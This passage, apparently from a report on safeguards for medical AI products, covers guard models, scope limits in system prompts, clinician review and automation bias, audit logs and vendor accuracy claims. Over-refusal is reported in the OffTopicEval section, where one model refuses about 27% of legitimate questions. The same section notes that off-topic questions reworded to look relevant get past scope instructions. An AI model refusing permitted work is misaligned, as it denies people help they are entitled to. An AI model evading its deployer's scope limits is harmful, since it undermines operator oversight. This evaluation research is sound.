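The benefit depends on the model behind the guard. If the 10 harmful queries resemble MEDHARM's, Llama without a guard would answer 0.16 of them unsafely on average, and Llama Guard would reduce that to 0.01. The hospital would therefore block about 4,900 legitimate questions for each unsafe answer it prevented. With OpenBioLLM, which would answer about six of the 10 unsafely, it would block about 120 for each one.

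Blocking 4,900 questions to prevent one unsafe answer seems excessive for a tool that only hospital staff use. The hospital would do better to choose a well-trained model and use the guard only to log suspicious queries. The choice is harder for a public chatbot, because more of its users may be at risk of harming themselves, and one detailed answer about a lethal overdose could lead to a death.

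### Keeping a model within its intended use

Neither MEDHARM's scoring nor a filter for false statements would catch correct advice that falls outside a product's intended use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that such advice may still breach regulations or the institution's own policy.

Vendors usually define a product's scope in the system prompt. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether written instructions can stop a model from giving the kind of advice that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Its 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter), describes the procedure in detail.

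The researchers told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. They also warned the models against giving specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in time-critical emergencies. In each of five clinical settings, the researchers asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model at each stage.

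| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama-3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Desperate intern | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

The preventive-care result is slightly worse than it looks, because in four of those 25 runs Llama-3 displayed device-like advice before replacing it with an apology. A quick reader could have seen the advice. Weissman said in an interview published in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that the models still gave device-like advice when the team included one example or several examples of acceptable answers in the prompt.

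All the suggestions were clinically appropriate. Some, like calling emergency services, are things a bystander should do, while others, like placing an intravenous line, need a trained clinician. The failure is harder to judge because a model that strictly followed its instructions might have withheld useful advice in an emergency. Training for helpfulness also pushes models away from following such instructions.

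The study is small, and both models are more than two years old. The team also seems to have typed the instructions into ordinary chat windows, and a model may follow the same text more closely when a vendor sends it as a system prompt. So the percentages probably don't describe current products. Still, the study found that a written rule can fail in every emergency test, which is a good reason for vendors to test their own products before making promises about scope.

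Weissman and his colleagues used FDA guidance from 2022, which has since changed slightly. In its January 2026 guidance, FDA states that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software merely because it gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical decisions has not changed. The emergency answers would therefore probably still count as device-like.

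A larger, newer test suggests that models differ widely in how well they keep to a stated scope. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, each with a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They then asked general-knowledge exam questions unrelated to the assistant's job. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model, refused 99% of these questions, Llama-3.3 70B refused 70%, and Llama-3.1 8B refused 25%.

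The 8B result contrasts with MEDHARM, where a model of the same name and size did very well. Safety training had apparently taught Llama to refuse dangerous questions, but it did not keep the model on topic when the question was harmless. A vendor has to test separately whether an assistant refuses dangerous questions and whether it stays on topic. It also has to test whether the assistant still answers legitimate questions, because Mistral 24B refused almost every off-topic question but also about 27% of legitimate ones.

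Better prompts help somewhat. Lei and colleagues added text that directed the model back to its assigned role, and this raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of off-topic questions by 41%. But when they reworded the questions to look relevant, most models answered most of them.

If a model acting outside its scope would have legal consequences, the vendor can enforce a list of permitted actions instead of relying on a prompt. The vendor cannot remove treatment advice from free text as reliably. Even with the guard agent in Google's AMIE study, one in ten consultations did not get a clear pass.

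### Which controls survive later fine-tuning

A vendor that fine-tunes a model needs to know which existing safeguards will still work afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, concludes that fine-tuning can remove controls inside the model, while external controls can persist. This conclusion is based on earlier research and vendors' documentation, not a new experiment.

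In MEDHARM, OpenBioLLM gave far more unsafe answers than the general Llama model, but with Llama Guard in front, the rate of unsafe answers fell to 0.1% for both. Llama Guard read only the questions, so changes to the main model's weights could not affect it. A filter that reads answers is somewhat less secure, because fine-tuning may change how the model words a dangerous answer.

An external control works only while someone keeps it switched on. A filter built into a developer's online service is not included with downloaded weights, so a vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to supply and maintain its own filter.

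### Cost, access and the choice of control

Training is expensive to do well, as the physicians' review of SafeMed-R1's data suggests, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. Its benefit reaches every product built on the model unless a vendor's fine-tuning removes it. A system prompt costs almost nothing to edit, but the vendor should rerun its tests after each change, which does cost money.

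Enforced rules mainly require upkeep and links to the patient's record, while filters require computing and staff time. According to Ansari, Amazon charges for its configurable filter, while OpenAI's moderation service is free.

Ansari's survey of vendor documentation also shows how much a customer's control over filters varies. Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm but keeps some other filters fixed. Customers of OpenAI's moderation service decide when to call it and what to do with the result. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, so customers can see that a refusal happened but can't inspect the mechanism. A hospital that buys a finished product may control none of these settings, because the product's vendor is the customer and makes the choices.

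The right approach depends on the risk. For example, a guard model for dangerous requests would give no protection against the 8-hour vancomycin order, however well it scored on MEDHARM.

| Control | Risks it addresses best | Strength of guarantee | Main costs | Who can change it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dangerous requests; poor clinical answers in general | None. It makes bad answers less likely, and later fine-tuning can undo it | Expert data, computing and retesting; little per answer | The model developer, or a vendor with the weights or a fine-tuning service | The developer sees the data and weights; hospitals can usually only test the answers |
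| System prompt | Work outside the intended use; wrong tone or format | Weak. The model may ignore it, and obedience varies widely between models | Very low, apart from retesting | The vendor, and sometimes the hospital | Whoever wrote it, and the hospital if the vendor shares it |
| Runtime enforcement | Forbidden actions; malformed output; doses outside a set table | Firm for the exact rule, if the data are right; none for anything the rule leaves out | Links to the patient record; upkeep of rules; manual work when the system stops an action | The vendor or hospital that owns the rules | Anyone with access to the rules and logs, who can repeat a decision |
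| Output filtering | Harmful content (guard models); fabrications (checks against the chart) | Partial. Every filter has misses and false alarms, and it may miss the same cases as the model | Computing and delay for each answer; staff time for alarms | The vendor or hospital may set thresholds; only someone with the weights can retrain a guard model | Word rules are readable; a closed guard model is open only to testing |

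## Does a clinician's review catch the remaining errors?

Training, enforced rules and filters all let some errors through, and many hospital products rely on the clinician who reads and signs the text to catch them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe that signature as the reassurance offered for AI scribes, which write up recorded visits. Experiments suggest that clinicians' review is less reliable than this implies, though how much less depends a great deal on the task.

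### Message drafts with planted errors

The closest test of everyday review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled drug name
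- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses, four of which contained errors. On average, each physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft without any edits, so at least another 20% edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

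These rates are rough because the study had only 20 physicians. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The study may also understate how often physicians miss errors in practice. Biro and colleagues suspect that the run of good drafts made the physicians less watchful, even though more than one in five drafts was flawed. Physicians reviewing drafts from a product that makes fewer errors could be even less watchful.

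### When the model gives wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

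Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. Making the advice optional did not prevent the lower scores, since about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

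These gaps are averages over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gaps on the other three were about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first diagnosis. But the comparison group had good advice on those three cases, so some of the gap is help that the other physicians didn't get. The trial can't separate that from harm caused by the flawed advice.

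*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a Spanish simulation in which 13 family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant also produced suggestions in the background when the physician couldn't see them, which makes it possible to separate its influence from mistakes physicians would have made anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who had not seen it.

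A good part of the apparent deference may therefore be errors that physicians would have made anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Overall, the assistant helped. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, because physicians without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the assistant's maker.

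The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, an earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

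People also defer to bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

### Where clinicians did better

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with images. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnoses, with its own errors uncorrected, in one of three formats.

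| Format | Model correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they followed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

*Where the model's explanation was wrong too.

The radiologists did far better than the physicians in Biro's simulation, rejecting about 70% of these wrong diagnoses in two of the formats. As the last column shows, they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the model's step-by-step reasoning as without it, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The model was also right more often when it gave its reasoning. When the team kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning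 had no significant effect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells before seeing an AI's figure. After seeing it, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They corrected only 29 wrong judgments, so the changes introduced slightly more errors than they fixed. Making their own estimate first may have protected them from being misled more often, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

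Evidence from live use is more reassuring, but it mostly measures how much physicians edit. Taylor et al. (2026) followed a scribe pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of their own notes and found no significant errors in 94.7% of them. If that sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes had a significant error. The true number could be higher, because physicians can't report errors they didn't notice. Physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

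UK general practitioners differ just as widely. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the 141 scribe users corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafted patient messages and edited nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. These clinicians seem more critical than the ones in Biro's simulation. But the simulation showed that an edited draft can still contain the dangerous sentence, so a high editing rate is poor evidence that review catches errors.

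### Why errors get past the reader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term describes this behavior as much as it explains it. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists conditions that can make the bias worse, including time limits, fatigue, financial incentives for speed, and a sense that someone else shares the responsibility. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time pressure left the rate of overturned judgments at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger.

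Checking also takes work. To see that the 8-hour vancomycin order is wrong, the doctor has to open the laboratory results, find the creatinine and work out the clearance. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

Fluent writing probably adds to the problem, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly. The nearest evidence is a study cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

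*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. I think this is weak evidence that the two are equally easy to catch, because there were only four flawed drafts and the patient's message gave physicians clues to what the draft had left out. Omissions should still be the hardest errors to see, because they leave no wrong sentence to correct. When a record summary leaves out a lung nodule, the clue may be in a report that the reader never opens.

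### Aids for the reviewer

**Links to sources.** A vendor can link each sentence in a draft to the passage in the chart or transcript that supports it. The argument for this is indirect. If people defer more to a draft when it is hard to check, making it easier to check should help. Links don't reveal omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. They can also make a sentence look verified when the linked passage differs slightly from it.

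**Highlighting doubtful output.** The best direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The software derived the rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

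This is a useful gain, but the trial tested the two cues together, so either one could account for it. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may be much worse at spotting mistakes they would also make. A green light on a wrong dose would presumably make the doctor less careful.

Explanations are a less dependable aid. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

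A reviewer with only two minutes can focus on the parts of a note most likely to cause harm. *One note in three* gives some idea of where to look. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The failures were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient details, and physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. On a sample of the notes, the failure rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the rules were for counting a failure.

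That supports a short checklist of allergies, drugs, doses and examination findings, though no trial in this group tested whether a checklist helps reviewers catch more errors. Hospitals can also reduce the amount of text to review. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and each unneeded draft took some attention away from the rest.

If two physicians reviewed the same text and each independently missed two-thirds of the errors, only 44% would get past both. In practice, they may miss the same errors, just as a guard model and the main model can, and each may feel less responsible because the other also signs. A second review also takes another physician's time, so it makes most sense for a few dangerous decisions.

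A language model is a cheaper second reviewer, but it can raise so many false alarms that clinicians learn to dismiss its warnings, which is known as alert fatigue. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues removed a single fact from each of 293 notes and had models compare the notes with the transcripts. When asked whether a note was accurate and complete, the models could barely distinguish the notes with a missing fact from the intact ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

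The table applies their rates to 1,000 notes, 154 of them with an omission, which is the share that the scribe study found.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged, of 154 | Complete notes flagged, of 846 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 62 | 269 | 19% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| A separate check for each fact | 38 | 23 | 62% |

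The first method finds slightly more omissions than the others, but a clinician would soon stop reading its warnings. The third names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so she can check the warning quickly. Even the better methods miss most omissions, and the alarm thresholds needed recalibration for real commercial notes. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI output, so they have a commercial interest in automated review, but they have released their test notes and prompts for others to check.

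### In charge, or only there to take the blame?

Some clinicians think a licensed professional must always make the final decision. Timothy Burdick, a physician who worked on a study of AI-drafted messages, says so in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* and doesn't expect that to change, however good the technology gets. There are good reasons for this view. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that drafts in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages often skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details. The clinician may also know things the model doesn't. TechTarget notes that an AI scribe works from what people say aloud, while the clinician also sees body language and hesitation.

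The opposing view is that signing often shifts blame to the doctor without giving her more control over the errors. She has little say over the other controls and may have only a minute for each draft. Fox and colleagues call the sign-off overloaded. If a vendor or hospital knows that reviewers miss two errors in three and still counts review as its main safeguard, the reviewer is really there to take responsibility when something goes wrong. The promised time savings make this worse, because they depend on her not checking every line against the chart.

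Defenders of review can answer that catching a third of errors is much better than catching none. Without the physicians, Biro's four flawed drafts would always have reached the patient. *AI Consilium* also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians using a language model did better on several diagnostic measures than clinicians alone, although the studies varied and had a substantial risk of bias. Physicians reviewing guardrailed AMIE's cases had weak results, but those results don't show that patients would be safer if nobody could refuse a plan.

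The critics' best reply is that they object to treating the clinician's review as a control without measuring how well it works, not to the review itself. They object especially when the vendor or hospital uses the review as a reason not to add a stronger control.

I find that reply persuasive. A doctor can have the final say over treatment without being the right person to blame for an error that the product gave her no practical way to see. Malpractice law governs how courts divide that blame, but a hospital can find out beforehand what its reviewers catch by repeating Biro's experiment with its own staff and drafts. If nine in ten doctors notice the 8-hour vancomycin interval, their review is a real safeguard against that error. If only three in ten do, the hospital should show the man's clearance beside the dose and have software hold the order until someone resolves the conflict.

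## How is a deployed system audited, and who does the work?

Auditors look for errors that got past the training, the rules, the filters and the doctor. Suppose the man with a clearance of 35 ml/min received vancomycin every 8 hours for two days before a pharmacist noticed. The hospital needs to know whether the model made up the interval, copied it from an old order or used last month's creatinine, because each fault needs a different fix. It can find out only if someone stored the right records when the model wrote the draft.

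### What an audit log must hold

Running the same request again is a poor substitute for a log because the software may pick tokens at random, the patient's chart has changed, and the developer may have replaced the model. The table lists what an investigator would need, and its last column describes a typical product that a hospital buys from a vendor.

| Item | What it would show in the vancomycin case | Who usually holds it |
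|---|---|---|
| Time, user and patient | Who asked for the draft, and when | Vendor and hospital |
| Input | Whether the model received today's creatinine or an old one | Vendor; the hospital has the chart, but often not the extract that the software sent |
| System prompt and its version | Whether the prompt told the model to check the clearance that day | Vendor |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update came shortly before the error | Vendor; only the developer knows what the update changed |
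| Retrieved documents | Whether the software found the current dosing table | Vendor, or the hospital if the documents are its own |
| Filter and rule decisions | Whether a check ran, and whether anyone overrode it | Vendor or hospital; the developer for filters built into its service |
| Draft and clinician's edits | Whether the "8" came from the model or the doctor | Vendor has the draft, hospital has the signed order |
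| Later events | Doses given and blood levels | Hospital |

No single party has the whole record, so even finding out who wrote "8" may require one document from the vendor and another from the hospital.

Hospitals' record systems log who opened which chart, but those logs don't capture the use of AI models. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for logging that use, with one record for each time software calls a model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and an event number, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, later outcomes and users' feedback. The software opens the record when the call begins, so the call is logged even if the model fails.

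MedLog puts retrieved passages and the model's intermediate steps in the artifacts field, which is optional. A vendor could therefore follow the format and still have no copy of the dosing table that the model had read, which could hinder an investigation. Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's note-writing product, can store the prompts, responses, timings and model settings for every step, but only if someone has switched on audit logging.

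### Privacy and sharing

A log this complete is itself a medical record, and it also shows how each clinician works. Noori and colleagues say it needs the safeguards required for other health data, including those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Hospitals should limit access to the log by role and record who reads it.

A log can store a pointer to a creatinine result instead of the result itself, which protects the patient if the log leaks. The pointer helps an investigator only if the hospital keeps old values. If the laboratory corrects the result and the system overwrites it, the pointer leads to a number the model was never given.

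Sharing logs between hospitals is harder still. A vendor looking for a rare fault would like records from every customer, but hospitals generally have to remove identifying details before pooling records widely. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires them to remove names, record numbers and most dates. The remaining text is still useful for testing a note-writer, and Canvas Medical prepared 736 real cases this way, using pattern-matching software and manual review. But without dates, an outsider can't tell whether a creatinine result was current. Noori and colleagues suggest analysing the data at each hospital and sharing only the results.

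A hospital can start logging without its vendor's help by recording calls at a gateway, the point where requests leave for the model. This suits a tool that the hospital runs itself, like Boston Children's Internal GPT. It is less useful for a product that runs on the vendor's computers, because the hospital sees only what goes to the vendor and what comes back, not the system prompt or the filter decisions.

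Hospitals must also decide how much to store. MedLog allows full records during a pilot or after a major update, then a sample once the system is stable. But a hospital that keeps full records for 5% of calls has a 95% chance of lacking the one it needs for the vancomycin order. It would be wiser to keep full records for all drug orders and sample the routine text. Those records may also matter as evidence in court.

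### What logs have revealed

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. The most instructive result came from an intensive care unit in Bern, where a conventional prediction model, BEACON, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old.

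A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as good news, but it fell because the model treated the lack of recent tests as a sign that nobody was worried. Nobody at the bedside had noticed the fault, and an earlier offline evaluation had found only a minor effect, partly because it left out the time points with missing measurements. An old creatinine result poses a similar danger in the vancomycin case.

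A pilot at the University of California San Diego logged a language model's answers to questions for a hospital quality report on sepsis. The software asked the model the same questions repeatedly, and pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But the model contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of patients when asked whether they had already left the hospital. Staff could therefore use the log to decide which answers to check first. Questions with consistent answers still need some review because, as with semantic entropy, a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

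### How many outputs does someone have to review?

Logs supply the outputs, but someone still has to judge whether they are right. Let p be the share of outputs with a serious error and n the number that reviewers pick at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this probability to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when errors are rare. The hours in the table assume five minutes per review, an invented but fairly modest figure.

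| True error rate | Outputs to review for a 95% chance of at least one error | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

The last row is about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 outputs, that supports the claim that fewer than 1 output in 100 is wrong, but no stronger claim. Three errors in 299 outputs are compatible with any error rate from 0.2% to 2.9%.

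The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If a hospital's auditors missed two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, they would need to review about 900 outputs instead of 299. Auditors should miss fewer, since they know to look for errors and aren't trying to clear an inbox. A hospital can check how many they miss by planting a few known errors in the sample.

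A random sample can also miss a small group of patients. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from a model for predicting missed appointments, made by the record-system company Epic. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Those appointments were only 0.07% of the records, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none of them. A hospital worried about vancomycin in patients with poor kidney function should sample those orders separately.

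Detecting a change in the error rate takes even more review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% after an update, a hospital would need to review about 2,300 outputs from before the update and as many from after it. This is a strong reason to run the old and new versions on the same test cases before release, as Canvas Medical does.

### Pieces Technologies and a rate of 1 in 100,000

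Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold software that summarised hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold.

A hospital that wanted to confirm the claim would have had to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error. If it found one, it would have had to review about 474,000 in total. No customer could realistically have done this alone. The company had generated over 5.4 million summaries, which was more than enough for the check. If exactly 1 in 100,000 contained a severe error, about 54 of those summaries would have one.

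The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and settled with the company in 2024. His office said the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was correct, and objected that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products.

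The settlement carried no fine. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* sets out what the company has to do for five years:

- define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure
- tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, and what the product is for
- disclose known risks and limitations, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.

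The attorney general can end the agreement after one year if the company asks.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide scale exists for the severity of errors in hospital summaries. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to distrust precise claims about error rates. The failure rate that Fox and colleagues reported for commercial scribes, for example, depended heavily on how strictly they counted failures. A vendor that defines "severe" narrowly enough can report almost any rate, so the requirement to publish the definition is probably the most useful term in the settlement.

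Smarter Technologies (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that it had bought Pieces and launched SmarterNotes, which combines note writing with billing software. In the press release, the company promises a product "ensuring every note is accurate" but attaches no figure to this claim. Auditors could disprove it by finding one wrong note, but they could not confirm it by checking a sample.

### Hyperscribe: testing each version before release

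The Hyperscribe evaluation by Shah and colleagues, published in April 2026, is the fullest public account of how a vendor audits its own clinical product. Canvas Medical, the vendor, paid for the study and employs four of its nine authors. The other five are clinicians who helped write the test criteria. The company has released the software's source code and the test data, so outsiders can check some of the work.

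Hyperscribe builds each chart entry in four steps:

1. Speech software turns the audio into a transcript that labels each speaker.
2. A language model turns the transcript into instructions, each tied to a permitted type of chart entry.
3. The model fills in the fields for each instruction, and the software matches drugs and diagnoses to standard codes. The software leaves out the patient's history here, so that the model doesn't fill gaps with old information.
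4. The software adds the full chart and produces a command, such as "Prescribe" or "Diagnose".

These steps make errors much easier to trace. If a doctor dictated vancomycin every 24 hours and the resulting command was for every 8 hours, engineers could tell from the logs whether the transcript was already wrong or the model had filled in the field incorrectly. They could then fix that step without changing the others.

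To compare versions, the team scores notes against criteria written for each case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, give the formula:

score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of criterion i, and sᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the note meets it. Clinicians write the criteria and set the weights, and a language model assigns sᵢ. Suppose a clinician gives the correct dosing interval a weight of 2, completeness 5 and lack of repetition 3. A note that is perfect except for the wrong dosing interval scores 80%. Depending on the weights, a set of notes can therefore have a high average score even when some of them are dangerous.

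Twenty clinicians wrote criteria for 823 cases, two sets per case. Each clinician first compared three to five notes and picked the best and the worst. The team accepted a set of criteria only if, over three scoring runs, the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 sets passed. In the 1,646 sets that the study used, the best note typically scored about 83 points above the worst. Some gap was guaranteed because the team had rejected any set that didn't show one.

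The scoring model is also very consistent, with a median difference of zero between repeated scores. But it could miss the same thing every time, and Fox and colleagues found that language models are poor at detecting omissions.

Before each release, the team runs the new version on all 823 cases, ten notes per case, for about $3,600. Switching to newer foundation models raised the median score by about 11 points. It helped the weaker notes more, raising the 25th percentile from between 50% and 58% to about 80%. But the standard deviation hardly changed, and at 28 points it is large enough that a minority of notes must still have scored very badly. Those notes deserve more attention from the company than the median does.

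Clinicians' comments from live use revealed faults that the test cases couldn't. For example, users could not stop a recording while it was paused, so the team redesigned the controls. Of the 107 comments, 42 concerned missing or inadequate chart entries, often a treatment plan that was too short, and eight concerned words attributed to the wrong speaker. After the team's fixes, clinicians made only two more complaints about wrongly attributed words. The team lists "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a complaint that needs longer research. That would be both a safety problem and a privacy breach, and would deserve far more of an auditor's time than the other 106 comments.

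Most of the cost was for 919 hours of clinicians' time, which comes to about $92,000 at the study's figure of $29.50 per accepted set of criteria. Computing cost another $25,334. A language model can write a set of criteria for about two cents. For the later versions, its rankings of notes agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other (0.42–0.46 versus 0.38–0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

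That result is a weaker case for replacing the clinicians than it appears. For the first four versions, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the model. Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better criteria from the model and partly to a ceiling effect, because once most notes score close to 100%, there is little left to rank. They recommend using criteria from both clinicians and the model. The clinicians also found treatment plans the hardest part to write criteria for, which is a concern because a wrong vancomycin dose would appear there.

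### Monitoring a shared skill or each use

A hospital may use the same model in different tools for drafting discharge summaries, notes and patients' instructions. The usual approach is to monitor each tool separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should mainly monitor the capabilities that several tools share, such as summarising, translating or extracting data.

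They start with how older medical AI fails. A model trained to predict sepsis in one hospital's patients gets worse as those patients change, so it makes sense to monitor it for that decline. A general language model was never trained specifically for that hospital's patients or for any one task. It is more likely to go wrong because a prompt, the input length or the model version has changed, and the same change can affect every tool that uses the model.

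Kellogg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which all three tools occasionally leave something out. The omissions look like isolated mistakes within each tool, but comparing the tools shows that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input fixes all three.

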